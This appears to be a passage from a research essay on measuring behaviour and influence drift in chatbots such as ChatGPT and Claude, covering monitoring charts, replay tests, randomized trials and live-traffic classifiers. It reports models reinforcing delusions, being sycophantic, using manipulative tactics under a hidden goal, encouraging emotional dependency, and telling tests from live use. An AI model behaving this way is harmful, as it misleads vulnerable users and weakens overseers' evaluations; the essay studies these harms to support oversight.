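None of these results is a significant increase by itself, since significance requires a z above 1.64, but the total passes 5 in the seventh week. By a standard approximation, an unchanged model would set off this chart about once in 940 weeks, so the chance of a false alarm in any one year is roughly 5%. If the true rate rose by one standard error, the chart would detect the rise after about 10 weeks on average. The stricter weekly test, which has a similar risk of false alarms, would take about 56 weeks.

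These figures assume that the tester collects new answers from both versions each week. If she saves money by reusing one old set of answers from the frozen version, a large chance error in that set will shift every week's result in the same direction, and the chart can show this as drift. The chart above detects only increases, so she needs a second one for decreases.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the threshold. Chauvin and colleagues, in their live monitoring, compared each day's log-probabilities with the previous day's. They flagged a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. This rule suits detecting a sudden replacement of the model, but it might never flag a system that learns from its users in many small steps, because each day would look much like the day before. Measuring the total change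 would require a comparison with the frozen release version.

### The same name, different behaviour

Researchers have been comparing versions of ChatGPT since 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to Kaplan, they found large changes on several tasks. They also reported that a version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked the same question again, which is the closest thing to a null test in the earlier literature. These versions were openly different releases, so the differences between them didn't show that OpenAI had changed a model without notice.

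In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested whether the API is a good guide to what people see in ChatGPT. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, signs of mania and similar subjects. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who could be led into delusional thinking but did not start it. For 20 turns, research assistants copied its messages into the ChatGPT website by hand and pasted the replies back to Kimi K2. The researchers also ran the same conversations through the API endpoints that OpenAI provides for evaluating the models used in ChatGPT.

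Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion, and four protective ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. Each instance scored 1 to 3 points, depending on its strength. The table gives average points per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

| System | Harmful behaviour | Protective behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
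| GPT-4o, ChatGPT website | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT website | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

GPT-4o looked much worse through the API than it was on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often. GPT-5 looked slightly better through the API, though with so few conversations those differences could be due to chance. A tester therefore can't correct API results by a fixed amount. The API and the website may differ in system prompts, safety filters or the routing of sensitive messages, and Kirgis and colleagues could not tell which mattered. They used temporary chats on the website, so memory can't explain the gap, and the effects of memory remain untested.

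On the website, GPT-5 behaved much better than GPT-4o, although its sycophancy still averaged 0.78 points per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often overall, but GPT-4o did so most around the fourth turn and then less and less, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on. An update can thus make a chatbot more helpful to someone in a worsening state without changing its average score for suggesting help, and a test of single replies would miss this.

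The API also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues took their method from the benchmark SpiralBench and compared their results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's results for the same 14 prompts in mid-August. In August, GPT-5's chat endpoint scored roughly ten times as high on harmful behaviour as on protective behaviour. In October, it scored far higher on protective behaviour than on harmful behaviour. GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that a difference between the two test procedures caused the reversal.

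This is strong evidence of a change, but it rests on 14 prompts, and the researchers did not measure the noise by repeating the test on a single date. GPT-5 graded the replies in this comparison. In the main study, the two human graders' totals correlated at only 0.52, and both agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with each other. The main results still held whichever grader the researchers used.

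OpenAI also had not promised that this endpoint would stay the same. Its documentation says the name points to whichever GPT-5 version ChatGPT currently uses. A name with a fixed date is a better basis for comparison. Log-probability tracking of one such version of GPT-4o detected no change between June and December 2025.

### Successive GPT models and delusions

Simulated users may not talk like people who are losing touch with reality. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to a chatbot. It included 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages, most from conversations with GPT-4o. For each user message, the tested model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. Later prompts left out the tested model's replies, so every model responded to the same history.

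GPT-5.1 then judged the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming that the user's ideas have great significance or expressing romantic feelings. In earlier comparisons with human labels, the judging method was 77.9% accurate. Its errors make the absolute rates uncertain, but they matter less when the same judge compares two models.

Delusional behaviour rose from 32.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies to about 50% of those from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6% of GPT-5.4's. A user who kept choosing the newest model would have received worse replies on delusions for a time and then much better ones. Sycophancy rose from about 21% with GPT-4 Turbo to 35.5% with GPT-4o, then returned to about 21% with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 discouraged violence or self-harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.2% for GPT-4 Turbo.

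The rise may be partly an artefact, because GPT-4o had written most of the conversations and may continue its own style more readily than another model would. But GPT-4.1 scored about as high, and the main changes kept the same direction when Moore and colleagues left out any one of the 18 participants.

The original replies were much worse than any of the new ones, showing delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again. Some of that gap is inevitable because the researchers had selected excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and a new attempt at the same reply will often be milder. But the original system may also have used memories, instructions or a different version of GPT-4o that the test lacked. If so, the results understate how often the behaviour occurred in the real product.

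Conversation length also affects a model's behavior. Adding 350 earlier messages before an excerpt raised the rate of failures to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. Two versions that look equally safe after 20 messages could therefore differ after several hundred, so a test for drift must include conversations as long as real ones.

Replaying a fixed conversation makes the comparison between models fair, but the user can't react to the new model's replies. In the test, someone who would have calmed down after a better reply from GPT-5.4 still sends the agitated message she once sent to GPT-4o.

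## How could one test whether people are influenced more than at release?

To test whether a chatbot whose answers have changed also influences people more, researchers would have to assign comparable groups to talk to either the current version or the frozen release version during the same weeks, then compare what the groups believe, choose and rely on. The design proposed below combines methods that researchers already use separately.

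### A trial that keeps the release version running

1. On release, the developer stores a complete copy of the system, with its weights, system prompt, run-time settings, tools and memory settings.
2. Researchers recruit people who agree to take part. They ask for opinions on a 0–100 scale, set a small decision such as dividing £100 between two funds, and record how often each person consults a chatbot before deciding something.
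3. A computer randomly assigns each person to the frozen version, the current version or no AI. Both versions have the same interface and name. The no-AI group reads a leaflet on the same topics.
4. Participants using a chatbot discuss those topics with it in one or more sessions.
5. Researchers repeat the measurements straight afterwards and again some weeks later.
6. They run the trial again with new participants on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and after each major update. Their threshold for raising an alarm has to allow for the repeated testing.

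Participants can recognize an old model by its ignorance of recent news, so the topics should not depend on recent news. Researchers can also check the whole procedure by randomly splitting the group using the frozen model and comparing the two halves, which should differ only by chance.

The frozen version should be tested again in every round because the public changes quickly. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-recruited 530 people who had rated chatbots two years earlier. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, and the share who had never used one had fallen from 19.4% to 2.1%.

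People's susceptibility can also change. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that people who played the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by AI afterwards. If 50% would otherwise have been persuaded, that means 37% were. The result only just reached statistical significance. Still, if many people became harder to persuade in a similar way between two rounds of testing, an unchanged chatbot would appear to have lost influence.

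### How many people it takes

Suppose that participants' final ratings have a standard deviation σ of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ of 2 points between the versions at the 5% significance level. Each group then needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 400}{4} = 1{,}570$$

people, or 3,140 for both versions.

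Comparing two separate trials, each with its own control group, takes four times as many. The average of a group of n people has a random error with variance σ²/n. Comparing two versions in one trial combines two such errors. With separate trials, the researchers subtract a control group's average from each version's average and then subtract one result from the other, which combines four:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{one trial}} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{two trials}} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}$$

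Because the variance is twice as large, each group needs twice as many people, and there are twice as many groups.

| Comparison | Groups | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two versions in one trial | 2 | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| Two separate trials, each with a control group | 4 | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| Two versions in one trial, to detect 1 point instead of 2 | 2 | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| Two versions in one trial, adjusting for starting ratings (correlation 0.7) | 2 | 801 | 1,602 |

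Even with 12,560 people, the separate trials would not isolate influence drift, because users may have become easier or harder to influence between the trials.

The no-AI group can be much smaller, because it is only needed to check whether either version has an appreciable influence. Comparing about 225 people with one of the larger groups is enough to detect an influence of 4 points. Paying all 3,365 participants for half an hour at £12 an hour, the rate in several recent trials, would cost about £20,000. If the chatbot has 500 million weekly users, the 3,140 participants who talk to it are equivalent to about one user in 160,000.

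Asking for opinions before the conversation reduces the number further, because much of the variation in final ratings comes from what people already thought. Researchers can fit

$$Y_{\text{after}} = a + b\,Y_{\text{before}} + D\,C + e$$

where Y is a participant's rating, C is 1 for the current version and 0 for the frozen one, and e is random error. D is then the estimated influence drift. If the two ratings have a correlation of r, the required number falls by a factor of 1 − r². In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of voice conversations, r was 0.94 in the control group, which would cut 1,570 people to 183. But those people had not talked to a model in between. A conversation moves some people more than others and so weakens the correlation, which is why the table uses 0.7.

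Participants can also discuss several topics, though researchers learn less from four conversations with one person than from one conversation with each of four people. If the results from one person's conversations have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 628 people having four conversations each, rather than the 393 it would need if those results were uncorrelated.

A trial that is too small can make two versions look equally influential. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports average belief shifts of 15.8 points for GPT-4o and 15.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 115 people took part in the replication with Gemini. With a standard deviation of 20, a group that small can reliably detect only differences of more than 5 points, however large the other group is. The averages also ignore the direction of each shift, so they count it as a shift when someone just answers a little differently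 the second time. A control group would show how much of the average shift was noise like this.

### Strong persuasion that mostly faded

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four live experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of them, participants rated one of ten policy proposals for the United Kingdom, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

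The human persuaders had strong incentives. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions, and they were also paid to research the topics. They later returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
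|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI raised it by 21.

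The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, sent after a delay of about 92 seconds. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered more. A drift trial therefore has to preserve both the speed and the length of the frozen version's replies. If a developer moves the frozen version to slower hardware, the current version could seem to have gained influence when the frozen one has lost some.

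In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated their policy proposals, five to ten months after the conversation, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When people from the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to AI were about as likely to return to the policy survey as those who had talked to a person.

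The fading makes late follow-ups a poor way to detect drift. If a 2-point difference between versions shrank in the same proportion, only 0.3 points would remain, and detecting that would take more than 70,000 people per group. A follow-up after a few weeks is more practical, since more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in the earlier political experiments. But these participants had at most a few conversations, whereas a regular user can have one every day. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, or each conversation merely renews a fading effect, is still unknown.

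### Four weeks without a comparison group

*Talk2AI* (2026), by Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, was designed to study repeated conversations. Italian adults were randomly assigned to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 or Mistral Large, and talked to that model once a week for four weeks about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. The published dataset contains 3,080 conversations from 770 people.

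After each session, participants rated how much the conversation had changed their opinion. These ratings can show whether people feel less affected by the fourth conversation than by the first, but people are not always aware of what has changed their minds. The study had no group without AI and did not ask for opinions on the topic before the first conversation, so it can't measure influence against a baseline. It can compare the four models if people did not drop out for reasons related to the model they used. A drift trial could use the same weekly sessions, but compare the frozen and current versions instead of four models and ask for participants' opinions before each session.

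### Manipulative replies and changed decisions

In harmful-manipulation trials at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues measured choices as well as opinions. Participants could sign a petition, stake a bonus on their investment plan, or give up part of a bonus to try a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were invented so that nobody lost money or harmed their health by following bad advice.

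The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as moving people towards the riskier of two funds. For one group of participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics. For another, they left out that instruction and told it not to deceive. The remaining participants read cards that favoured one side.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers asked the model for such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Yet both kinds of conversation changed people's opinions and actions by similar amounts. Appeals to fear and guilt were more common in conversations that failed to influence people. The appeals may have backfired, or the model may have turned to them when a participant resisted. Either way, a developer can't estimate a change in influence by counting manipulative replies.

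The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where participants found it repetitive. Results differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either the United Kingdom or the United States. A drift trial limited to British politics could therefore miss a change in the model's influence on Indian investors.

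### Ability and unprompted influence

The expert-persuasion and harmful-manipulation trials measured what a model can do when told to pursue a goal. Even in the DeepMind group where the model was not told to manipulate, it had a hidden aim. A chatbot helping with a savings decision would not normally have one. *Talk2AI* comes closer to unprompted influence because its models had no position to defend, but their instructions were also unusual. Carrillo and colleagues told them to point out fallacies in the user's arguments and never let the user change the subject.

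*The AI's Poker Face* reports that voice conversations with a model shifted people's opinions even when the model was not instructed to persuade, and that the size and direction of the shift depended on the stance involved.

A drift trial needs to test both how well a model persuades when instructed to and how much it influences people without such an instruction, because one can change without the other. The ability to persuade matters because a company or a campaign can add that instruction at any time, and an update may increase the ability without ordinary users noticing. Unprompted influence matters because it affects everyone who asks for advice. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have passed a test of persuasion on command, since it made the model more likely to agree with users, which is different from persuading them.

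In the test where researchers assign the model a position, they can measure how far people move towards it. In the test without an assigned position, they have to look for other effects, such as whether people become more certain of what they already believed, choose the option the model recommended, or consult the chatbot about something they could have decided alone. Running both tests doubles the number of people who talk to a chatbot, to 6,280 for the 2-point example. Effects may also be smaller when the model has no assigned position, so detecting them may require even more people.

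### Memory, novelty and old safety faults

Trials with new participants measure the influence of a system that has little information about its users. To include the effect of stored information, researchers would have to recruit long-standing users and compare the current version, with its notes about them, to the frozen version without notes. Two more groups, one using the current version without notes and one using the frozen version with them, would show whether a difference came from the new model or from the notes.

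The new model may also use the notes differently from its predecessor. A test for that would compare the effect of the notes in the two versions. This is a difference between two differences, so detecting 2 points takes 12,560 people, as with two separate trials.

People may also respond to a new version mainly because it is new, and that effect can fade, as it seemed to with the warmer models in the four-week trial. To measure this, researchers can give the current version to one group four weeks before another. In the fifth week, both groups use the same version, so a difference between them comes from how long they have had it.

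To measure slower effects, a company can use a long-term holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old version for months while others receive the updates. This could show whether the current version gradually makes people rely on it more, which a one-week A/B test can't. It would also measure the distress of losing a familiar chatbot, because the holdout group would not experience that loss. However, holdout users miss new features and may leave or open another account. Some may also become attached to the old version and feel the same distress when the trial ends.

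A frozen version also keeps its old faults. In the replayed conversations about delusions, GPT-4 Turbo discouraged violence or self-harm far less often than GPT-5.4. Assigning a suicidal person to the older model to measure drift would be indefensible. Researchers can exclude people at high risk, restrict the topics, put the same modern safety filter on both versions, and agree in advance when to stop the study.

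The shared filter removes some of the old version's harmful influence, so if better filtering was the main improvement since release, the trial will miss most of that improvement. Researchers can study the effect of better filtering by replaying old conversations, which exposes nobody to the faulty version.

### Who takes part and who stays

If only 2% of users are highly susceptible, a group of 1,570 contains about 31 of them. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a difference of 14 points or more. To detect a 2-point drift among susceptible users, researchers would have to screen about 78,500 people per group or recruit from places where such users are common, such as support groups. They would also have to define who counts as susceptible before seeing the results, because if they compare many small groups, at least one will probably show an alarming difference by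 chance.

Ordinary demographic categories may not identify these users. Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants in 14 ways, into 49 groups, and AI was significantly more persuasive than humans in 45 of them. But they recruited volunteers from a survey site, and someone in a delusional crisis is unlikely to sign up for a paid study of political opinions.

Asking for consent adds to this selection. Participants should know that they may receive an outdated version and that the study concerns a chatbot's effect on them. Knowing this may make them more careful than ordinary users, which would reduce the influence of both versions. Researchers can wait until afterwards to explain which effect they were testing, as Akbulut and colleagues did with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz. People who have had that explanation are no longer typical users, which is a good reason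 to recruit new participants for every round.

Dropout can bias the comparison. Suppose both versions move half of their users by 8 points and the rest not at all, so the true average is 4 in each group. If the current version annoys people and half of its unmoved users leave the study, while everyone in the other group stays, the average among its remaining users is 5.3. The researchers would report a drift of 1.3 points when there was none.

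Dropout is a particular problem in long trials. Of the 2,644 people who registered for *Talk2AI*, 814 finished all four weeks and 770 passed the quality checks. At that rate, researchers would need to register about 5,400 people to end up with 1,570. Recruiting more people restores the trial's precision but doesn't remove the bias from dropout, so researchers should ask everyone for a final rating, including those who have stopped using the chatbot.

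Researchers can also calculate how much dropout could have biased the result. In the first two expert-persuasion experiments, fewer people dropped out after talking to AI than after talking to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds, a method that removes participants from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share. Removing those with the highest ratings gives a lower limit for the effect, and removing those with the lowest gives an upper limit. AI was still more persuasive at the lower limit.

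### When simulated users can stand in for people

Language models that play users are cheap and never drop out. They would also allow tests that are too dangerous to run on people, such as long conversations with a user in crisis. But for a drift trial, the opinions they express would have to change in the same way as people's opinions do, and by about as much.

*PRISM-X* directly compared simulated users with real ones. Its 530 participants talked to four versions of a chatbot based on Llama models and ranked them, and GPT-4o then played each participant in the same experiment. On average, the simulated users ranked the four versions in the same order as the people had, but they picked the same favourite as the person they were playing only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing.

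Such errors about individuals might not matter in a drift trial, which compares averages. But the chatbots also behaved differently with simulated users, scoring 0.41 points higher for sycophancy on a ten-point scale than they did with people. That difference is almost as large as the 0.50-point increase that fine-tuning on people's ratings had produced in conversations with people. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in real ones.

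The simulated users strongly favored whichever version was listed first. They ranked it best 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7% of the time, while people showed little such preference. If a tester always listed the current version first, this bias alone could make it look better than the frozen one, so Kirk and colleagues recommend randomizing the order. Their simulation was fairly simple, and more advanced methods may do better.

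Rankings also measure what people like, not how far a conversation changes their beliefs. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested belief change directly in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They asked 391 people in the United Kingdom for their opinions on three topics before and after reading Reddit comments, then had six models simulate each person. When the models were given the person's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no systematic error in the average final opinion, partly because errors on different topics cancelled out.

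The simulated people changed their minds more often than the real ones but by smaller amounts. All six models failed when they had to invent the starting opinions. Pohl and colleagues warn that errors can build up because each round starts from the opinions simulated in the previous one. A simulated month of conversations could therefore become very inaccurate even if the first day was realistic.

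Simulated users also respond to different arguments than people do. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people mark the replies that changed their view. Only one reply in each pair had changed the person's view. The models judged every reply separately and were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. They gave emotional appeals too little weight, so if an update made a chatbot use more of them, tests with simulated users might underestimate its effect on people. Using several models as judges would not solve this, because the models agreed with one another more than with the people.

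Simulations are more useful for preparing a trial. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) gives a draft questionnaire to 50 simulated people and uses their reasoning to check whether different groups understand the questions the same way. Researchers can also run hundreds of conversations with simulated users to find topics on which the two versions behave differently, then spend their budget for human participants on those topics.

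Simulated users could also help between rounds of human trials if they prove accurate. To check this, researchers would run simulated copies of the participants alongside each human trial, starting from the participants' real opinions, and see whether the copies show the same difference between chatbot versions. If they do over several updates, the developer could use them to decide when to bring the next human trial forward. The simulator would have to stay frozen too, since an update to it could look like a change in the chatbot. A simulated result of "no change" should not postpone a scheduled trial, because these simulators have missed effects that appeared in people.

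## What can monitoring of real conversations show?

A trial with a few thousand volunteers is too small to catch most rare harms, and it has to exclude the people most at risk. But a chatbot's developer has a record of what the system wrote to millions of people, some of them in crisis. This record is good evidence of how the system behaves in real use, but much weaker evidence of its effect on users.

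### How developers measure live traffic

Millions of chats are too many for people to read, and many users would object to having theirs read. Developers therefore take a random sample and have language models label each conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built for this purpose. The system, also called Clio, uses AI to find patterns across conversations, so staff can study usage without reading raw chats.

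Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used this method on 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads users to believe false things, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

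| What the classifiers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe risk of any kind, in chats about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in chats about health | about 5% |
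| The same, in chats about software | under 1% |

The severe cases included Claude confirming a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against him. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations a day.

Sharma and colleagues checked the classifiers against human labels. The screening kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, and over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. Agreement within one level is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, and a one-level error can turn "mild" into "moderate", the threshold for many of the study's comparisons.

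Developers also learn from users' reports. Giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in Claude shares the conversation with Anthropic. OpenAI uses AI judges to look for chats in which the user's mood worsens. It has found that these chats are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave.

However, these reports can miss harms that users enjoy. Among more than 500,000 rated Claude conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which the user had adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average only when there were signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. A company that relied on complaints might therefore learn about an AI-written message that ended a friendship but miss a conspiracy theory that the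 user still believes.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% would be 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had led to about 80% fewer replies in live traffic that fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance.

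These are OpenAI's own figures, and outsiders can't check them. The company calls the user rates an initial analysis and warns that later measurements may not be comparable because its definitions and tools keep changing. To establish a trend, it would have to run the same classifier on old and new conversations.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI later did this for a different measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they counted replies that encouraged harmful dependency, exclusivity or manipulation in the user's relationship with the chatbot. The rate was 12.6 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 32.1 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If these rates come from the full samples of about 200,000 and 700,000 conversations, they represent roughly 25 and 225 such replies, so chance can't explain the difference. The rate more than doubled within a few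 months, but the cause could be a change in the model or in its users.

### Why a rising rate need not mean a changed model

Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's conversations are about relationships, and that problems occur in 5% of those and in 0.5% of all others. The overall rate is 0.95%. If conversations about relationships grow to 20% of the total, the overall rate rises to 1.4%, even though the chatbot handles each kind of conversation as before.

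One remedy is to reweight the results to a fixed mix of topics. If $w_k(t)$ is the share of topic k at time t and $p_k(t)$ is its problem rate, the raw rate R and the reweighted rate R* are

$$R(t) = \sum_k w_k(t)\,p_k(t), \qquad R^{*}(t) = \sum_k w_k(0)\,p_k(t)$$

where time 0 is the release. In the example, R* stays at 0.95%.

Sharma and colleagues faced this problem when they classified rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. High-risk topics had become more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so a change in topics can't be the whole explanation. The new models can't fully explain the rise either, because it continued over several months instead of appearing all at once.

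The users may have changed in ways that topic labels don't capture. For example, if relationship chats shifted from first dates to divorces, reweighting by topic wouldn't correct for that. Signs of vulnerability also became more common, perhaps because people grew more willing to confide in Claude.

The mix of people who gave ratings may also have changed. Suppose 10,000 rated chats include 300 disempowering ones and 5,000 complaints about wrong answers. If a better model halves the complaints, the same 300 chats make up 4% of the ratings instead of 3%. Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the increase to any single cause.

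Reweighting can also hide real influence drift. If an update makes a chatbot warmer and people start confiding in it about their marriages, the update has caused the growth in relationship chats, but the fixed weights remove that growth from the results. Finding out whether a new version attracts such conversations requires randomly assigning users to versions.

### Replaying old conversations

A second remedy is to give the new version conversations that users had with the old one and grade its next reply, as *DelusionEval* did with conversations about delusions. Write r(X, Y) for the problem rate when version X replies to conversations that users had with version Y. The change from an old version O to a new version N is then

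$$r(N,N) - r(O,O) = [r(N,O) - r(O,O)] + [r(N,N) - r(N,O)]$$

The first bracket compares two versions on the same conversations. The second compares one version on old and new conversations.

When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4, emotional reliance occurred in 10.6 replies per 100,000, so the first bracket is −2.0 and the second is +21.5. Taken at face value, these figures mean that GPT-5.4 was no worse than GPT-5.2 on the same conversations, and that the whole increase came from a change in what users said.

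That reading is too simple, because the replay didn't fully reproduce the live product. OpenAI generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found that such mismatches caused most of their largest errors. They estimate that without the mismatches, no forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for emotional reliance was wrong by a factor of 3, so the mismatch must explain some of that error.

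The second bracket can also contain effects of the new model, because the user wrote her messages to the old version and, as in *DelusionEval*, can't react to the new one. If GPT-5.4 replies more warmly than GPT-5.2 did to a lonely user, she may say something more intimate next, and the conversation may move towards dependence over ten turns. The replay misses this because it stops after one reply. In the live product, those later messages are part of GPT-5.4's traffic, so the formula counts them as a change in conversations even if the model caused that change. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but the simulated users may not have reacted as real people would.

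Replay does better on some other behaviours. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared replay with OpenAI's usual tests across three releases, on categories of prohibited content such as hate and extremism. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the usual tests did so in 7. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. But across all 20 behaviours tracked for GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

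Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of live ones and at least 98.9% of examples in ordinary evaluations. OpenAI has since used replay before launching GPT-5.5, with conversations from GPT-5.4's traffic.

### Tests built from past failures

Developers also build difficult tests from real conversations that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports one such test, in which acceptable replies on emotional reliance rose from 50.7% for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 97.6% for the October version. Failures fell by 95%, more than the 80% drop OpenAI estimated for live traffic. Like the *DelusionEval* excerpts, such tests can exaggerate progress, because their builders choose cases that older models handled badly.

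Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyses about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Anthropic then took conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, presented the earlier replies to newer models as their own, and graded what they wrote next. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations. Because models tend to stay consistent with earlier replies, this test shows whether a new model can change course after sycophantic replies, but not how often it would give such replies in a new conversation.

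Difficult tests and live traffic can also give different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with live users, and says it will investigate the disparity. The simulated users were deliberately adversarial, so the model may have become worse only in unusual conversations. The live experiment may also have been too small to detect the change.

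### Rare harms and false alarms

Live traffic contains far more rare events than a trial does. At a rate of 0.076%, a severe risk of distorted beliefs would appear in about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations but in only one or two of 1,570. Detecting a change in something rarer can still take a very large sample. The OpenAI researchers found unsafe replies on self-harm at a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. An experiment would need about 2.1 million replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase from that rate. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

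Classifier errors matter more when a problem is rare. If its true rate is p, and the classifier catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the share it flags is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

Suppose that 0.1% of conversations contain the problem, and that a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It then flags 0.19% of all conversations, and fewer than half of the flagged conversations contain the problem. If an update makes the chatbot's tone more affectionate, and the classifier now wrongly flags 0.2% of the conversations without the problem, it flags 0.29% of all conversations. The measured rate has risen by about half, although the problem is no more common than before.

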